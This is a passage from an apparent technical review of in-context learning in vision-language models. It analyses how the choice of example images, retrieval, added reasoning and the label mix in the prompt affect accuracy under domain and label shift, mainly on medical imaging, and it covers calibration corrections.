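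Prompt layout is another candidate. In Zhang and colleagues' template, each label follows its own image. Zhou and colleagues instead listed the labels together, in the form "Image 1 is melanoma", and then asked for the class of the next image. This layout requires the model to match each number to its image. No one has tested the two layouts on the same images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

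When Zhou and colleagues repeated the HAM10000 test with GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, even a random example from another domain raised accuracy above the zero-shot level. The losses with one example are therefore evidence only about Gemini Pro in this set-up. They also can't be attributed to domain shift, because the study has no condition with examples from the same domain as the test images.

The scoring rule explains part of the result on questions about images. Huang and colleagues show a case in which the exact-match rule marked a correct answer from OpenFlamingo wrong because it had two words and the accepted answer had one. A model learns from matched examples how long an answer should be and how to phrase it, which raises its score even if it learns nothing else. It can learn the wrong form from another dataset's examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that models such as OpenFlamingo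 may learn only the format from examples.

Their appendix supports this reading for one direction of the swap. IDEFICS2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gained nothing on OK-VQA from 16 random TextVQA examples. But 16 random OK-VQA examples raised its accuracy on TextVQA from 64.6% to 68.6%, slightly more than 16 matched examples did (67.5%). If a difference in images or subject matter were the obstacle, it should have blocked the transfer in both directions. Perhaps the short answers in OK-VQA are useful examples for TextVQA, but words copied from signs and labels are poor examples for OK-VQA.

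Huang and colleagues then tested newer open models on ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and had another language model judge the answers. The gap between matched and shifted examples no longer had a consistent direction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for instance, did better on A-OKVQA with examples from ScienceQA than with matched ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because most scores with examples were below the zero-shot scores, and when matched examples don't help a model, replacing them can't remove a benefit.

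These experiments also differ in what shifts. A new hospital changes how the images look but not what counts as a tumour. Moving from TextVQA to OK-VQA changes what counts as a good answer, so the examples could mislead even a model that interprets them all correctly. This distinction matters most when a system chooses the examples automatically.

### Choosing the most similar examples

If randomly chosen examples are unreliable, searching for better ones may be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues argue that the potential gain is large, citing their test of 77 tumour queries with 50 examples each. But as explained earlier, guessing would produce nearly the same result.

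The paper reports the zero-shot result for this test as both 44 correct out of 77 and 54.55%, but 44 out of 77 is 57.1%, and 54.55% corresponds to 42. The claimed potential gain of 40.25 points depends on the lower figure. The researchers also cite a query with a mean accuracy of 70% and a variance of 21% as a sign of how much the examples matter. The variance adds no information, because when outcomes are either right or wrong, a mean of 0.7 always gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

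The standard way of choosing examples is retrieval by similarity. A vision encoder, often CLIP, turns the query and every labelled image in a pool into feature vectors. If z(x) is the vector for image x, the similarity between the query x_q and a pool image x_j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(x_q, x_j) = z(x_q) · z(x_j) / (‖z(x_q)‖ ‖z(x_j)‖).

The system ranks the pool by this number and puts the K highest-ranked images in the prompt with their labels. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025), a study of image captioning, places the most similar image last because models tend to give the last examples more weight.

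Similarity is useful only if the encoder bases it on features relevant to the label. In the tumour task, an encoder trained on web images may give two patches a high similarity score because of their colour. For a query from a new hospital, it would then retrieve patches with a similar stain, which may not show the same tissue. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieval with CLIP beat random choice on all four of their datasets, by between 1.4 and 7.2 points. It beat zero-shot accuracy only on Camelyon17, by 5.7 points, and fell below it by 1.1 points on the COVID set, 2.9 on NIH-Chest and 3.9 on HAM10000.

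Huang and colleagues report that retrieval beats random choice when the pool matches the queries and loses to it when the pool is shifted. Their retriever compares the questions as well as the images. The results with 16 examples, in per cent, come from their appendix:

| Queries and model | No examples | Matched, random | Matched, retrieved | Shifted, random | Shifted, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
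| OK-VQA, IDEFICS2-8B | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| OK-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.1 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 48.5 |
| TextVQA, IDEFICS2-8B | 64.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 75.5 |

The pattern holds for OK-VQA, most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where retrieval scored 3.9 points higher than random choice with the matched pool and 4.8 points lower with the shifted one. It does not hold for TextVQA, where retrieval from the matched pool was worse than random choice for both models, and IDEFICS2 did best with examples retrieved from the wrong dataset.

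A plausible reason is that similar questions in OK-VQA tend to have similar answers. For a question about the kind of train in a photograph, retrieval returns other questions about trains, and the model can copy an answer that several of them share. Copying works much less well in TextVQA, where the answer is usually written in the query image. When TextVQA supplies the examples for an OK-VQA query, their answers are words read off the example images, and retrieval picks the examples that look most relevant, which makes them harder to ignore than random ones.

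### What theory says about retrieval from a shifted pool

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, analyse the problem mathematically for tasks with two labels. They treat the model as a voter that gives the majority label among the examples, and they compare two prompts of n examples each. One contains the nearest neighbours of the query from a large pool, which may be shifted. The other contains random examples from the same distribution as the queries, and the vote uses the nearest few. "Excess error" means the error above that of the best possible predictor. For a large enough pool, they prove that

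excess error with retrieval ≤ ε + C · (λ² / κ^(β+1)) · n^(−(β+1)/2).

Here ε is the largest share of queries for which the pool's labels may be unreliable, including those where the pool favours the opposite label. For the other queries, κ measures how strongly the pool's labels favour the correct label. The number λ limits how much more or less common any kind of input can be in the pool than among the queries. β is larger when there are fewer inputs for which both labels are almost equally likely, and C is a constant.

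The last term shrinks as the prompt grows, but ε remains. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method with access only to the pool can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 in every case of this kind. The bound for random matched examples has no such floor, but it shrinks more slowly. When β and the smoothness of the task both have the typical value of 1, ten times as many examples cut this bound by a factor of 4.6 and the shrinking part of the retrieval bound by a factor of 10. Retrieval is more efficient because every example in the prompt is close to the query.

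Changing hospitals ideally leaves ε at zero, because the same tissue gets the same label everywhere. The shift then raises λ, which loosens the bound without creating an error floor. But λ is finite only if every kind of query also occurs in the pool. If the new hospital uses a stain that no pool image has, and the encoder's features depend on the stain, the guarantee does not apply. Replacing TextVQA with OK-VQA raises ε instead, because the expected answer to similar inputs differs between the datasets. The theory covers only two-label tasks, so it applies to these visual questions only by analogy.

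In simulations with 16 examples, Zhu and colleagues found that retrieval from the shifted pool beat random matched examples until the pool's labels were reversed for about 40% of inputs. With longer prompts, retrieval lost its advantage at much smaller shares. They then had Qwen3.5-4B predict one person's ratings at a time, using sentences that many people had rated for sentiment, with disagreement on about 40% of the labels. Retrieval from that person's own earlier ratings beat a random selection of them. When the pool also held ratings by 100 other people, retrieval still beat random examples from that person with up to 16 examples. As the share of other people's ratings grew, retrieval became less accurate, until random examples from the right person were better. The problem persisted in a model with 27 billion parameters.

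These experiments used numbers and text, and they compared examples retrieved from the pool with random matched ones. They therefore don't directly explain why, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, retrieved examples did worse than random ones from the same shifted pool. They do support Zhu and colleagues' practical advice that a small pool labelled in the right way can be better than a large mixed one.

### Training an encoder to ignore the domain

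Zhou and colleagues tried to make retrieval robust by changing what the encoder treats as similar. Their method, InvariantSelectPR, trains a CLIP encoder on the labelled images of the source domains, separately for each dataset. The training objective adds two losses. One is the usual classification loss, which penalises the encoder when a classifier attached to it assigns the wrong label. The other is a contrastive loss. For an image with features z, it is

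L = −log [ exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · z_k / τ) ],

averaged over the images. The vector z⁺ belongs to another image of the same class, possibly from another domain, and the sum runs over the images with which z is compared. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Two tumour patches with different stains might start with a similarity of 0.2, while a tumour patch and a normal patch with the same stain have a similarity of 0.8. With only these two comparisons, the loss is 1.04. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. The encoder therefore learns to place images of one class together whatever their stain. After training, retrieval proceeds as before with the new features, and Gemini receives the nearest images as examples. With one example, average accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

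| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot | Random | Nearest by CLIP | InvariantSelectPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| COVID | 3 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 32.6 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 40.9 |
| NIH-Chest | 15 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

With seven examples, the gains over zero-shot accuracy reached 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 on HAM10000. The journal version, *From Small to Large* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025), renames the method ICL-DG and reports the same gains. It describes choosing examples as a way of giving the model a suitable Bayesian prior.

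The averages again hide large differences between domains. On the COVID set, the method raised accuracy by 22.9 points in one domain and lowered it by 22.3 in the other. On HAM10000, it raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points in three domains and lowered it by 17 in the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much each loss contributes. With one example, average accuracy over the four datasets was 39.1% for plain CLIP, 40.9% after training with the classification loss alone, and 43.1% with both losses. On HAM10000, the classification loss alone accounted for 9.1 of the 11.7 points gained. DINO, an encoder that learns from images without labels, averaged 41.8% with no extra training. Replacing CLIP with DINO therefore gave about two thirds of the full method's gain.

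### A classifier as the fair comparison

InvariantSelectPR doesn't change Gemini's weights, but it needs a labelled dataset from the source domains and a round of training. The same resources could be used to train an ordinary classifier instead of using the multimodal model, so zero-shot accuracy is too weak a comparison for a method like this.

For a stronger comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a CLIP encoder on the source domains with a similar objective and used it to classify the queries directly. It beat Gemini's zero-shot accuracy by 32.4 points on Camelyon17 and 12.3 on HAM10000. Without any prompt, the classifier thus achieves nearly all of InvariantSelectPR's 34.2-point gain on Camelyon17 and almost three quarters of its gain on HAM10000. InvariantSelectPR's reported lead over the classifier is 1.4 points on Camelyon17, about six images in 450, and 4.4 points on HAM10000.

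Even these leads are probably overstated, because the researchers tried one to seven examples and reported the best accuracy for InvariantSelectPR. The multimodal model's contribution is clearer on the COVID and NIH-Chest sets, where the classifier scored 5.3 and 1.5 points below Gemini's zero-shot accuracy, while Gemini with examples matched or slightly exceeded it. Gemini's own knowledge may have compensated for poor examples on these sets.

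A vote among the labels of the retrieved images, which Martvel and colleagues used as a control, would be an even closer comparison. If the encoder already groups the images by class, most of the seven examples will share a label, and Gemini only has to repeat it. Without that control on Camelyon17, the 34.2 points don't show that Gemini learned from other hospitals' tumour images.

Later methods train the retriever on feedback from the multimodal model. In *GRIP*, Allabadi, Sodano and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 16 nearest neighbours of each training image, one at a time, and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. They then trained the retriever to place those closer to the image and the others further away. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this beat the best similarity-based retriever by 0.7 points on textures, 3.1 on satellite images and 4.9 on pet breeds. With Idefics2-8B, the differences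 were 5.5, −0.7 and 0.4 points. The retriever also worked with models that had not supplied the feedback. On science questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.8% with CLIP retrieval to 85.9%.

Allabadi and colleagues argue that similarity is a poor guide because the helpful neighbours had an average rank of about 8 out of 16, where a random order would give 8.5. This measure exaggerates the problem because it counts a neighbour as helpful whenever the model answers correctly with it, even if the model would have been right anyway. For a query that the model always gets right, all 16 neighbours count as helpful, so their average rank is 8.5.

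In *ActICL* (2026), the multimodal model learns to search for examples, inspect them and search again. This improved accuracy by an average of 11.6 points over similarity-based retrieval across seven benchmarks and three models. Examples chosen this way also improved the results of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, by 3.5 points. GRIP takes its examples from the training data of the same dataset as the queries, and ActICL's averages don't show how well it works when the examples come from a different hospital than the test images. A retriever trained on feedback from one domain could learn to choose examples in ways that fail in another.

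### Worked reasoning in the examples

An example can contain an explanation as well as a label. For a tumour patch, the explanation might be that the nuclei are large and irregular. This description could transfer to images from a new hospital better than the example image does, because it includes the relevant features and leaves out the stain.

*Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this idea, though its experiments put no examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's explanations of why a picture shows a printer were similar across paintings, clip art, product images and photographs. On wildlife pictures from different cameras, letting InternVL3-8B reason before answering raised the probability it assigned to the correct label by 43 percentage points. This does not mean accuracy rose by 43 points, because a model that has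 just named an animal in its reasoning will be nearly certain of the matching label. Training the model on GPT-4o's reasoning made it 0.9 points less accurate than training it on the labels alone.

Huang and colleagues tested whether including reasoning in the examples helps. They first had each model write an explanation for every example, so that the examples had the same form as the answer the model was meant to give. Models trained to reason did better with these explanations than with bare labels. One such model, LLaVA-CoT, scored 51.0% on a set of multi-step questions called M³CoT when given eight examples with explanations, compared with 42.3% for eight examples without them and 56.3% for no examples.

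More accurate explanations did not consistently improve results, whether the researchers removed examples that the model had answered wrongly or supplied the dataset's own explanations. Some larger models did gain from matched examples with reasoning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 71.4% to 74.7% on M³CoT. When Huang and colleagues swapped ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, the reasoning models showed the same mixed pattern as the others, so there is no sign that explanations helped the examples transfer better between datasets.

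Similarity is also less reliable for choosing examples with useful explanations. For LLaVA-CoT, examples retrieved by similarity did worse than random ones, even when the pool matched the test data. Huang and colleagues suggest that two similar questions can need quite different arguments, and that random examples show a wider variety of them.

Research on text gives somewhat better results across domains. In *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models two worked examples from mathematics before a logic problem, or two from logic before a mathematics problem. They chose the examples by comparing only the neurons that respond alike in both domains. From mathematics to FOLIO, a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 63.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.7% to 85.8% for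 Qwen3-8B. In most other cases the change was about a percentage point or less. For comparison, they also tested examples with explanations written by a language model, which lowered accuracy in 26 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The selection rule, as printed, needs clarification. It picks units whose average activity in both domains is above the combined average of the two, or below it in both. Two groups can't both be above their combined average, or both below it, so the researchers must have computed something else. In a control with randomly selected units, Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.3% on FOLIO, which suggests that the choice of units accounts for less than half of the gain there. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), another study of text, attributes such gains to examples that correct the structure of the model's reasoning.

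The closest test with images comes from robotics. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives a robot's control model a demonstration of a task, either as camera frames or as structured text listing the steps and movements. Adding frames helped slightly when the scene looked like the training data. When the scene's appearance changed, the frames became unreliable, probably because the model was matching the demonstration's appearance to what it saw. Most of the information that transferred was in the text. But a robot's task can be written as a sequence of steps, and it is less clear that words can convey the difference between normal tissue and an early tumour.

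## How the mix of labels in the prompt changes predictions

Examples from the same hospital as the queries can still mislead a model if their mix of labels differs from that of the queries, which is called label shift. If a model treats the mix in the prompt as the mix among the queries, Bayes' rule predicts which errors it will make and how often.

### The mix as a moving threshold

Suppose that a model reduces each tissue patch to one score s, which is higher the more the patch resembles a tumour. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is

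ln(odds of tumour given s) = ln(frequency of s among tumours ÷ frequency of s among normal patches) + ln(share of tumours ÷ share of normal patches).

The first term depends on the image, and the second depends only on the mix of labels, or base rate. "Tumour" is the better answer when the two terms add up to more than zero. Changing the mix adds the same amount to the log odds of every query, so the ranking of the queries from least to most suspicious stays the same and only the threshold between the two answers moves.

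Suppose the scores form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for tumours and −1 for normal tissue. The image term is then 2s. If the classes are equally common, the threshold is s = 0 and the model gets 84% of each class right. With seven tumours and one normal patch in the prompt, the model predicts tumour when 2s + ln 7 > 0, so the threshold drops to −ln 7 / 2 ≈ −0.97. It now classifies 98% of tumours correctly but only 51% of normal patches. If half of the queries are tumours, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 74%.

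When seven in eight queries really are tumours, the lower threshold is the best possible one, with 92% accuracy compared with 84% for a threshold of zero. Following the mix in the prompt is therefore sensible, but it becomes harmful when that mix is unrepresentative. In the worst case, the mix is reversed so that seven in eight queries are normal, and accuracy drops to 57%.

The loss also depends on how hard the images are. On balanced queries, the same calculation gives these accuracies, in per cent:

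| Centres of the two classes | Prompt 4:4 | Prompt 6:2 | Prompt 7:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 (hard) | 69.1 | 61.0 | 53.3 |
| ±1 | 84.1 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| ±2 (easy) | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

When the images are easy to classify, few queries fall near the threshold, so moving it changes few predictions. If the model can't tell the classes apart at all, its accuracy on balanced queries is 50% wherever the threshold lies.

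Eight examples are weak evidence about a base rate, so a careful statistician would not assume that the true odds are 7 to 1. Someone who initially considered every tumour rate equally likely would expect a rate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, after seeing seven tumours in eight patches. Using odds of 4 to 1 instead of 7 to 1 raises accuracy in the ±1 case from 74% to 79%. If a user picked the examples by hand to illustrate the two classes, their proportions are not evidence about the queries, and the model should ignore them. Few prompts explain how their examples were chosen, so even an ideal model could not know how far to adjust its predictions.

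### Label shift on three medical datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested eight examples per prompt in mixes from 1:7 to 7:1. The examples and queries came from the same domain, and the queries stayed balanced throughout. The results in the conference paper are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, so they describe GPT-4V and an early Gemini, not the newer models in the rest of the conference paper. The accuracies are in per cent:

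| Mix in the prompt | GPT-4V, XCOVFour | GPT-4V, NIH-Chest | GPT-4V, CT-XCOV | Gemini, XCOVFour | Gemini, NIH-Chest | Gemini, CT-XCOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:7 | 90.8 | 71.9 | 44.5 | 73.2 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| 2:6 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 47.1 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| 4:4 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 54.0 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| 6:2 | 95.8 | 67.5 | 50.2 | 69.9 | 62.7 | 73.2 |
| 7:1 | 95.0 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 69.9 | 60.3 | 74.2 |
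| No examples | 44.9 | 69.2 | 44.3 | 74.0 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

The last row comes from the matched-example experiment in the 2024 version because the label-shift experiment has no zero-shot condition. Gemini's balanced results are the same in both experiments, so both probably used the same queries.

Accuracy was lower with an unbalanced prompt than with a balanced one in 22 of 24 comparisons on the same model and dataset. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for Gemini on CT-XCOV at 2:6. The average drop was 6.1 points, about a third of the 19 points that balanced examples added on average over zero-shot. Accuracy with unbalanced prompts was still above zero-shot in 19 of the 24 cases. Three of the five exceptions are among Gemini's four unbalanced results on XCOVFour, where balanced examples had added only 9 points.

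The count of 22 out of 24 overstates the evidence, because each balanced result is the baseline for four comparisons. If one balanced run went well by chance, all four comparisons would show a loss. A fairer count is that the balanced prompt ranked first among the five mixes in five of the six columns. If the mix made no difference and the columns were independent, the balanced prompt would rank first in at least five columns about 0.2% of the time.

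Even that count depends on one questionable baseline. The 2024 version gives two results for GPT-4V with eight balanced examples on CT-XCOV, 43.8% in the matched-example experiment and 54.0% in the label-shift experiment. The 10.2-point difference is larger than any drop in GPT-4V's score from an unbalanced prompt. If Zhang and colleagues had used the lower figure as the baseline, all four unbalanced mixes would have scored above it on that dataset. The balanced prompt would then come first in four of six columns, which would happen by chance about 1.7% of the time. The mix still probably affects predictions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

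The pattern of losses also fits the threshold account poorly. In the worked example, a 7:1 prompt lowers accuracy almost three times as much as a 6:2 prompt. In the experiment, the two most extreme mixes lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on average, and the two milder ones lowered it by 6.3. A moving threshold also cannot explain why GPT-4V fell to 44.5% on CT-XCOV, a task with two classes. On balanced queries, a misplaced threshold can reduce accuracy to 50% but not below it, unless the model ranks the images worse than chance. Sampling error or unusable answers probably account for the drop below 50%.

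GPT-4V's accuracy on XCOVFour instead rose from 91.7% to 95.8% with a 6:2 prompt. A model can favour one class for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and a prompt dominated by the other class would then counteract that bias by shifting the decision threshold. Consistent with this, accuracy rose with both mixes that favoured one class and fell with both that favoured the other. But it fell by 9.7 points with the 2:6 prompt and by only 0.9 with the more extreme 1:7 prompt, which a simple bias can't explain.

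Zhang and colleagues write that changing the mix of labels in the prompt changed the proportions of the predicted labels, but their table contains only overall accuracy. Accuracy for each class would help distinguish two explanations. The model may infer from the prompt how common each label is, or it may have too little information about the rare class, since a prompt with one normal patch instead of four shows less of what normal tissue looks like. A lack of information would only make the model get more of the rare class wrong, while inferring label rates would also make it get more of the common class right. BiasICL, a later study of medical images, found that predictions follow the label rates in the prompt.

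The experiment also doesn't test queries with the same unbalanced label mix as the examples, so it can't show whether following that mix helps when the queries share it. If a 7:1 prompt raised accuracy on 7:1 queries, the losses on balanced queries would be a side effect of a generally useful inference. The current results don't show whether the model learns base rates or just repeats the most frequent answer.

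### Majority and recency bias in language models

Researchers first studied how the mix of labels affects predictions in text-only models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to classify other reviews, half of which were positive. When one label was more common in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter version predicted that label far too often, which they called majority label bias.

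Models also tend to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, which is called recency bias. When a prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the queries negative, so the last label outweighed the majority. Changing only the order of one set of four examples moved accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%. An experiment on label mixes therefore needs to vary the order or at least fix it, because the position of the single minority example in a 7:1 prompt could matter as much as the mix.

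When a prompt has only one example, that example's label is both the majority label and the most recent one. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 often repeated this label. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, the model's average accuracy dropped from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

The words used as labels also affect predictions. On the same encyclopedia task, where all classes were equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 classes, the model tended to predict a label more often if its word was more common on the web (r = 0.67). This bias comes from training and is present even without examples in the prompt. The threshold for predicting a label therefore depends on the label words, the mix of labels in the prompt and the order of the examples.

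Zhao and colleagues concluded that the biases are usually a simple shift in the output. For one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a probability of over 50% for "positive". Raising the cut-off to 68% would have produced an accuracy of 94%, so the model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the 50% cut-off was too low.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested this idea more directly by comparing how well a model ranks the queries with how well it labels them. It measured ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In the worked example above, AUROC is 92% for every mix. With GPT2-XL and four film reviews in the prompt, AUROC was typically above 95% and hardly changed with the mix or order of the reviews. Macro-F1, a measure of correct labelling that gives each class equal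 weight, rarely reached 80% and varied widely. The average probability of "positive" rose with the number of positive examples and exceeded 50% unless all four examples were negative, so GPT2-XL was biased toward "positive".

### Why some studies find little effect

A comparison of in-context learning with ordinary training seems to contradict these results. In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave three language models 16 examples from six text datasets and concluded that label imbalance matters little. For GPT-J, the largest model, average macro-F1 was 50.6% with a nearly balanced prompt, 52.7% with medium imbalance and 45.9% with high imbalance. In the two-class tasks, "high" meant about 15 examples of one class and one of the other. Imbalance lowered the score more when the same model was trained on the same 16 examples, from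 49.9% to 35.3%.

These averages are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, since GPT-J's scores had standard deviations of 14 to 17 points. The three models also scored only 39% to 54% on the two-class tasks, while random guessing on a balanced two-class task gives a macro-F1 of about 50%. As the worked example shows, a model that barely uses the inputs has little accuracy to lose when the threshold moves. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that moderate imbalance does not reliably hurt weak models on text tasks, and it provides little evidence about models that can do the task well.

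Zhao and colleagues measured which labels the model predicted, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues measured its score. A shift in predictions can leave the score unchanged, or raise it if the shift offsets an existing bias. This may be why GPT-J and GPT2-XL had their best average scores under medium imbalance.

### Newer models

Recency bias seems to have reversed in some newer models. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added examples to prompts for Qwen2.5 language models and measured how the average probability of each label changed. Predictions tended to move away from the label just added. This "anti-recency" effect weakened as the prompt grew from 3 to 20 examples.

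They also found that an example's influence depends on how surprising its label is, measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that label just before reading it. Among both positive and negative examples, the more surprising ones moved predictions further towards their own label. A count of labels is therefore only a rough guide to a prompt's bias. A textbook tumour, which the model would have classified correctly anyway, should shift the threshold less than a tumour it would have classified as normal.

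Larger models and those trained to follow instructions also show label bias. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten language models on 279 tasks and divided the standard deviation of each task's class accuracies by the overall accuracy, so zero means the model does equally well on every class. The value was at least 0.6 with two examples or none and around 0.4 with eight, and further examples hardly reduced it. For comparison, the 7:1 prompt in the worked example would give 0.31. Accuracy became more even across classes with size and instruction training, but the average label probabilities often moved further from an equal split.

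For multimodal models, a 2026 experiment shows how easily text in the prompt can move the threshold. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked open models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Let m be the log odds of "yes". The passage changed it in a regular way:

m with the passage ≈ a · m without it + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether an object is in the picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. With these values, the model answers "yes" only if its log odds without the passage were above 1.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.91, a probability of 87%. The irrelevant text raised this threshold about as much as it would rise if "no" were seven times as common as "yes" (ln 7 ≈ 1.95).

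Yet LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell by only 0.7 points, because few of its answers were close to the threshold. On MME, a broader test, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 10.6 points with the same kind of text. These results concern unrelated text, not label rates, but they show that a moving threshold causes errors in multimodal models. The slope of 0.55 means that the passage favoured "no" and also weakened the influence of the image, which a change in base rate would not do. Adding a constant to the log odds would therefore not fully undo the passage's effect.

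### Reweighting by the label rates

If the prompt has the wrong base rate, a user who knows the right one can substitute it. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each label y by a ratio:

corrected p(y | query) ∝ p(y | query, prompt) × p_test(y) ÷ p_ICL(y).

Here p_test(y) is label y's share of the queries and p_ICL(y) is its share of the prompt examples. ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. For balanced queries, the correction divides the odds of tumour after a 7:1 prompt by seven, which brings the probability of tumour for the unclear patch in the earlier example back down from 78% to 33%.

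This correction is exact only if the model fully adopted the 7:1 ratio. If the mix had no effect and the 33% came from the image alone, the same division would lower the probability to 7% and bias the prediction towards "normal". The correction therefore needs the base rate implied by the model's behaviour, which the ratio of labels in the prompt may estimate poorly.

*Generative Calibration* estimates the implied rate by having the language model write 100 new inputs in the style of the examples. The model then classifies them, and the average probability it assigns to each label serves as the estimate of p_ICL(y). Across 12 text tasks and 12 models, this raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points. A multimodal model that outputs only text can't generate new tissue patches, so the method can't be applied directly to image tasks.

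The other term in the ratio, p_test(y), is often unknown, but statistical methods can estimate it from unlabelled data. One method starts with a guess, reweights all the predictions, takes their average as the next guess and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that two such methods were so unstable that they performed worse than the uncorrected model. It therefore assumes, like most work on calibration, that all labels are equally common.

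### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to measure the bias of a prompt without extra data. The idea is to ask the model about an input with no content, for which it should have no preference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the instructions and examples as they are, and put "N/A" in place of the query.
2. Record the model's probability for each label.
3. For each real query, divide the probability of every label by the one recorded for "N/A".
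4. Choose the label with the highest result.

With one negative and one positive review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the empty input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Correcting for this bias means that a review must exceed 61.8% to count as positive. Zhao and colleagues based their correction on the average probabilities for three empty inputs and raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points. These probabilities reflect the combined effect of the label mix, the label words and the order of the examples, so the user doesn't have to separate them.

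The method fails when the empty input is not neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans towards "yes". The correction then pushes real queries towards "no" by an amount unrelated to the prompt's bias.

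In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a bias that testing with an empty input does not reveal. On a task of detecting hate speech in tweets, GPT-J favoured neither label when the query consisted of random English words. When the random words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%, so the task's vocabulary alone pushed it towards one answer. Fei and colleagues suggest that medical descriptions could similarly push a model towards "sick". There might be a visual counterpart in GPT-4V, which called most normal lymph-node patches tumours when it had no examples.

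Their remedy replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test data, about as many as in a typical query, and averages over 20 such sequences. On three sets of tweets, GPT-J's macro-F1 with eight examples was 50.8% without correction, 48.4% after calibration with "N/A" and 64.2% with words from the tweets. Increasing the number of examples to 16 did not remove the problem, since GPT-J's uncorrected score was 53.7%, below its zero-shot score of 56.0%.

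Newer models often do worse after the original correction. Reif and Schwartz found that it brought little or no improvement and increased label bias in instruction-trained models. Tan and colleagues applied it to two Qwen2.5 models on eight text datasets, with three examples in each prompt, and it lowered accuracy in 10 of 16 cases, by up to 7.7 points. These models may process "N/A" as a statement that the answer is missing or does not apply, which would make it a poor stand-in for an input without content.

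Images have no obvious equivalent of "N/A". A black or white square is the simplest candidate, but a model could classify an empty patch as normal tissue because it contains no tumour. Scrambled pieces of real slides would be closer to the method of Fei and colleagues, because they would keep the stain and texture but not the arrangement of the cells. But some signs of a tumour are visible in single cells, so the pieces would have to come from both classes in equal numbers to be neutral.

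### Calibration with real queries

Zhou, Wan and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by using the queries themselves. Their method, Batch Calibration, runs the model on M unlabelled queries with the same prompt and computes the average score of each label. It then subtracts this average from the score of the label for every query:

corrected score of y for query x = score(y | x) − (1/M) Σᵢ score(y | xᵢ).

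The scores are log probabilities, so a label that the model favours regardless of the input loses its advantage. The method needs no labels or extra model calls, and it applies to images as easily as to text. Zhou, Wan and colleagues report better results than earlier corrections on more than ten text and image tasks, using CLIP and the language model PaLM 2. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the method lowered accuracy in only 2 of 16 cases and raised average accuracy by 2.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.4 for the larger.

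A prompt biased towards tumours and a hospital with many tumour patients both raise the average score for "tumour". Batch Calibration removes both effects, so it does the most damage when the model had no bias to begin with. In the worked example with centres at ±1, suppose the prompt is balanced and seven in eight queries are tumours. The average log odds are then 2 × (7/8 − 1/8) = 1.5. Subtracting this moves the threshold from 0 to 0.75 and lowers accuracy from 84% to 64%, whereas always answering "tumour" would score 87.5%.

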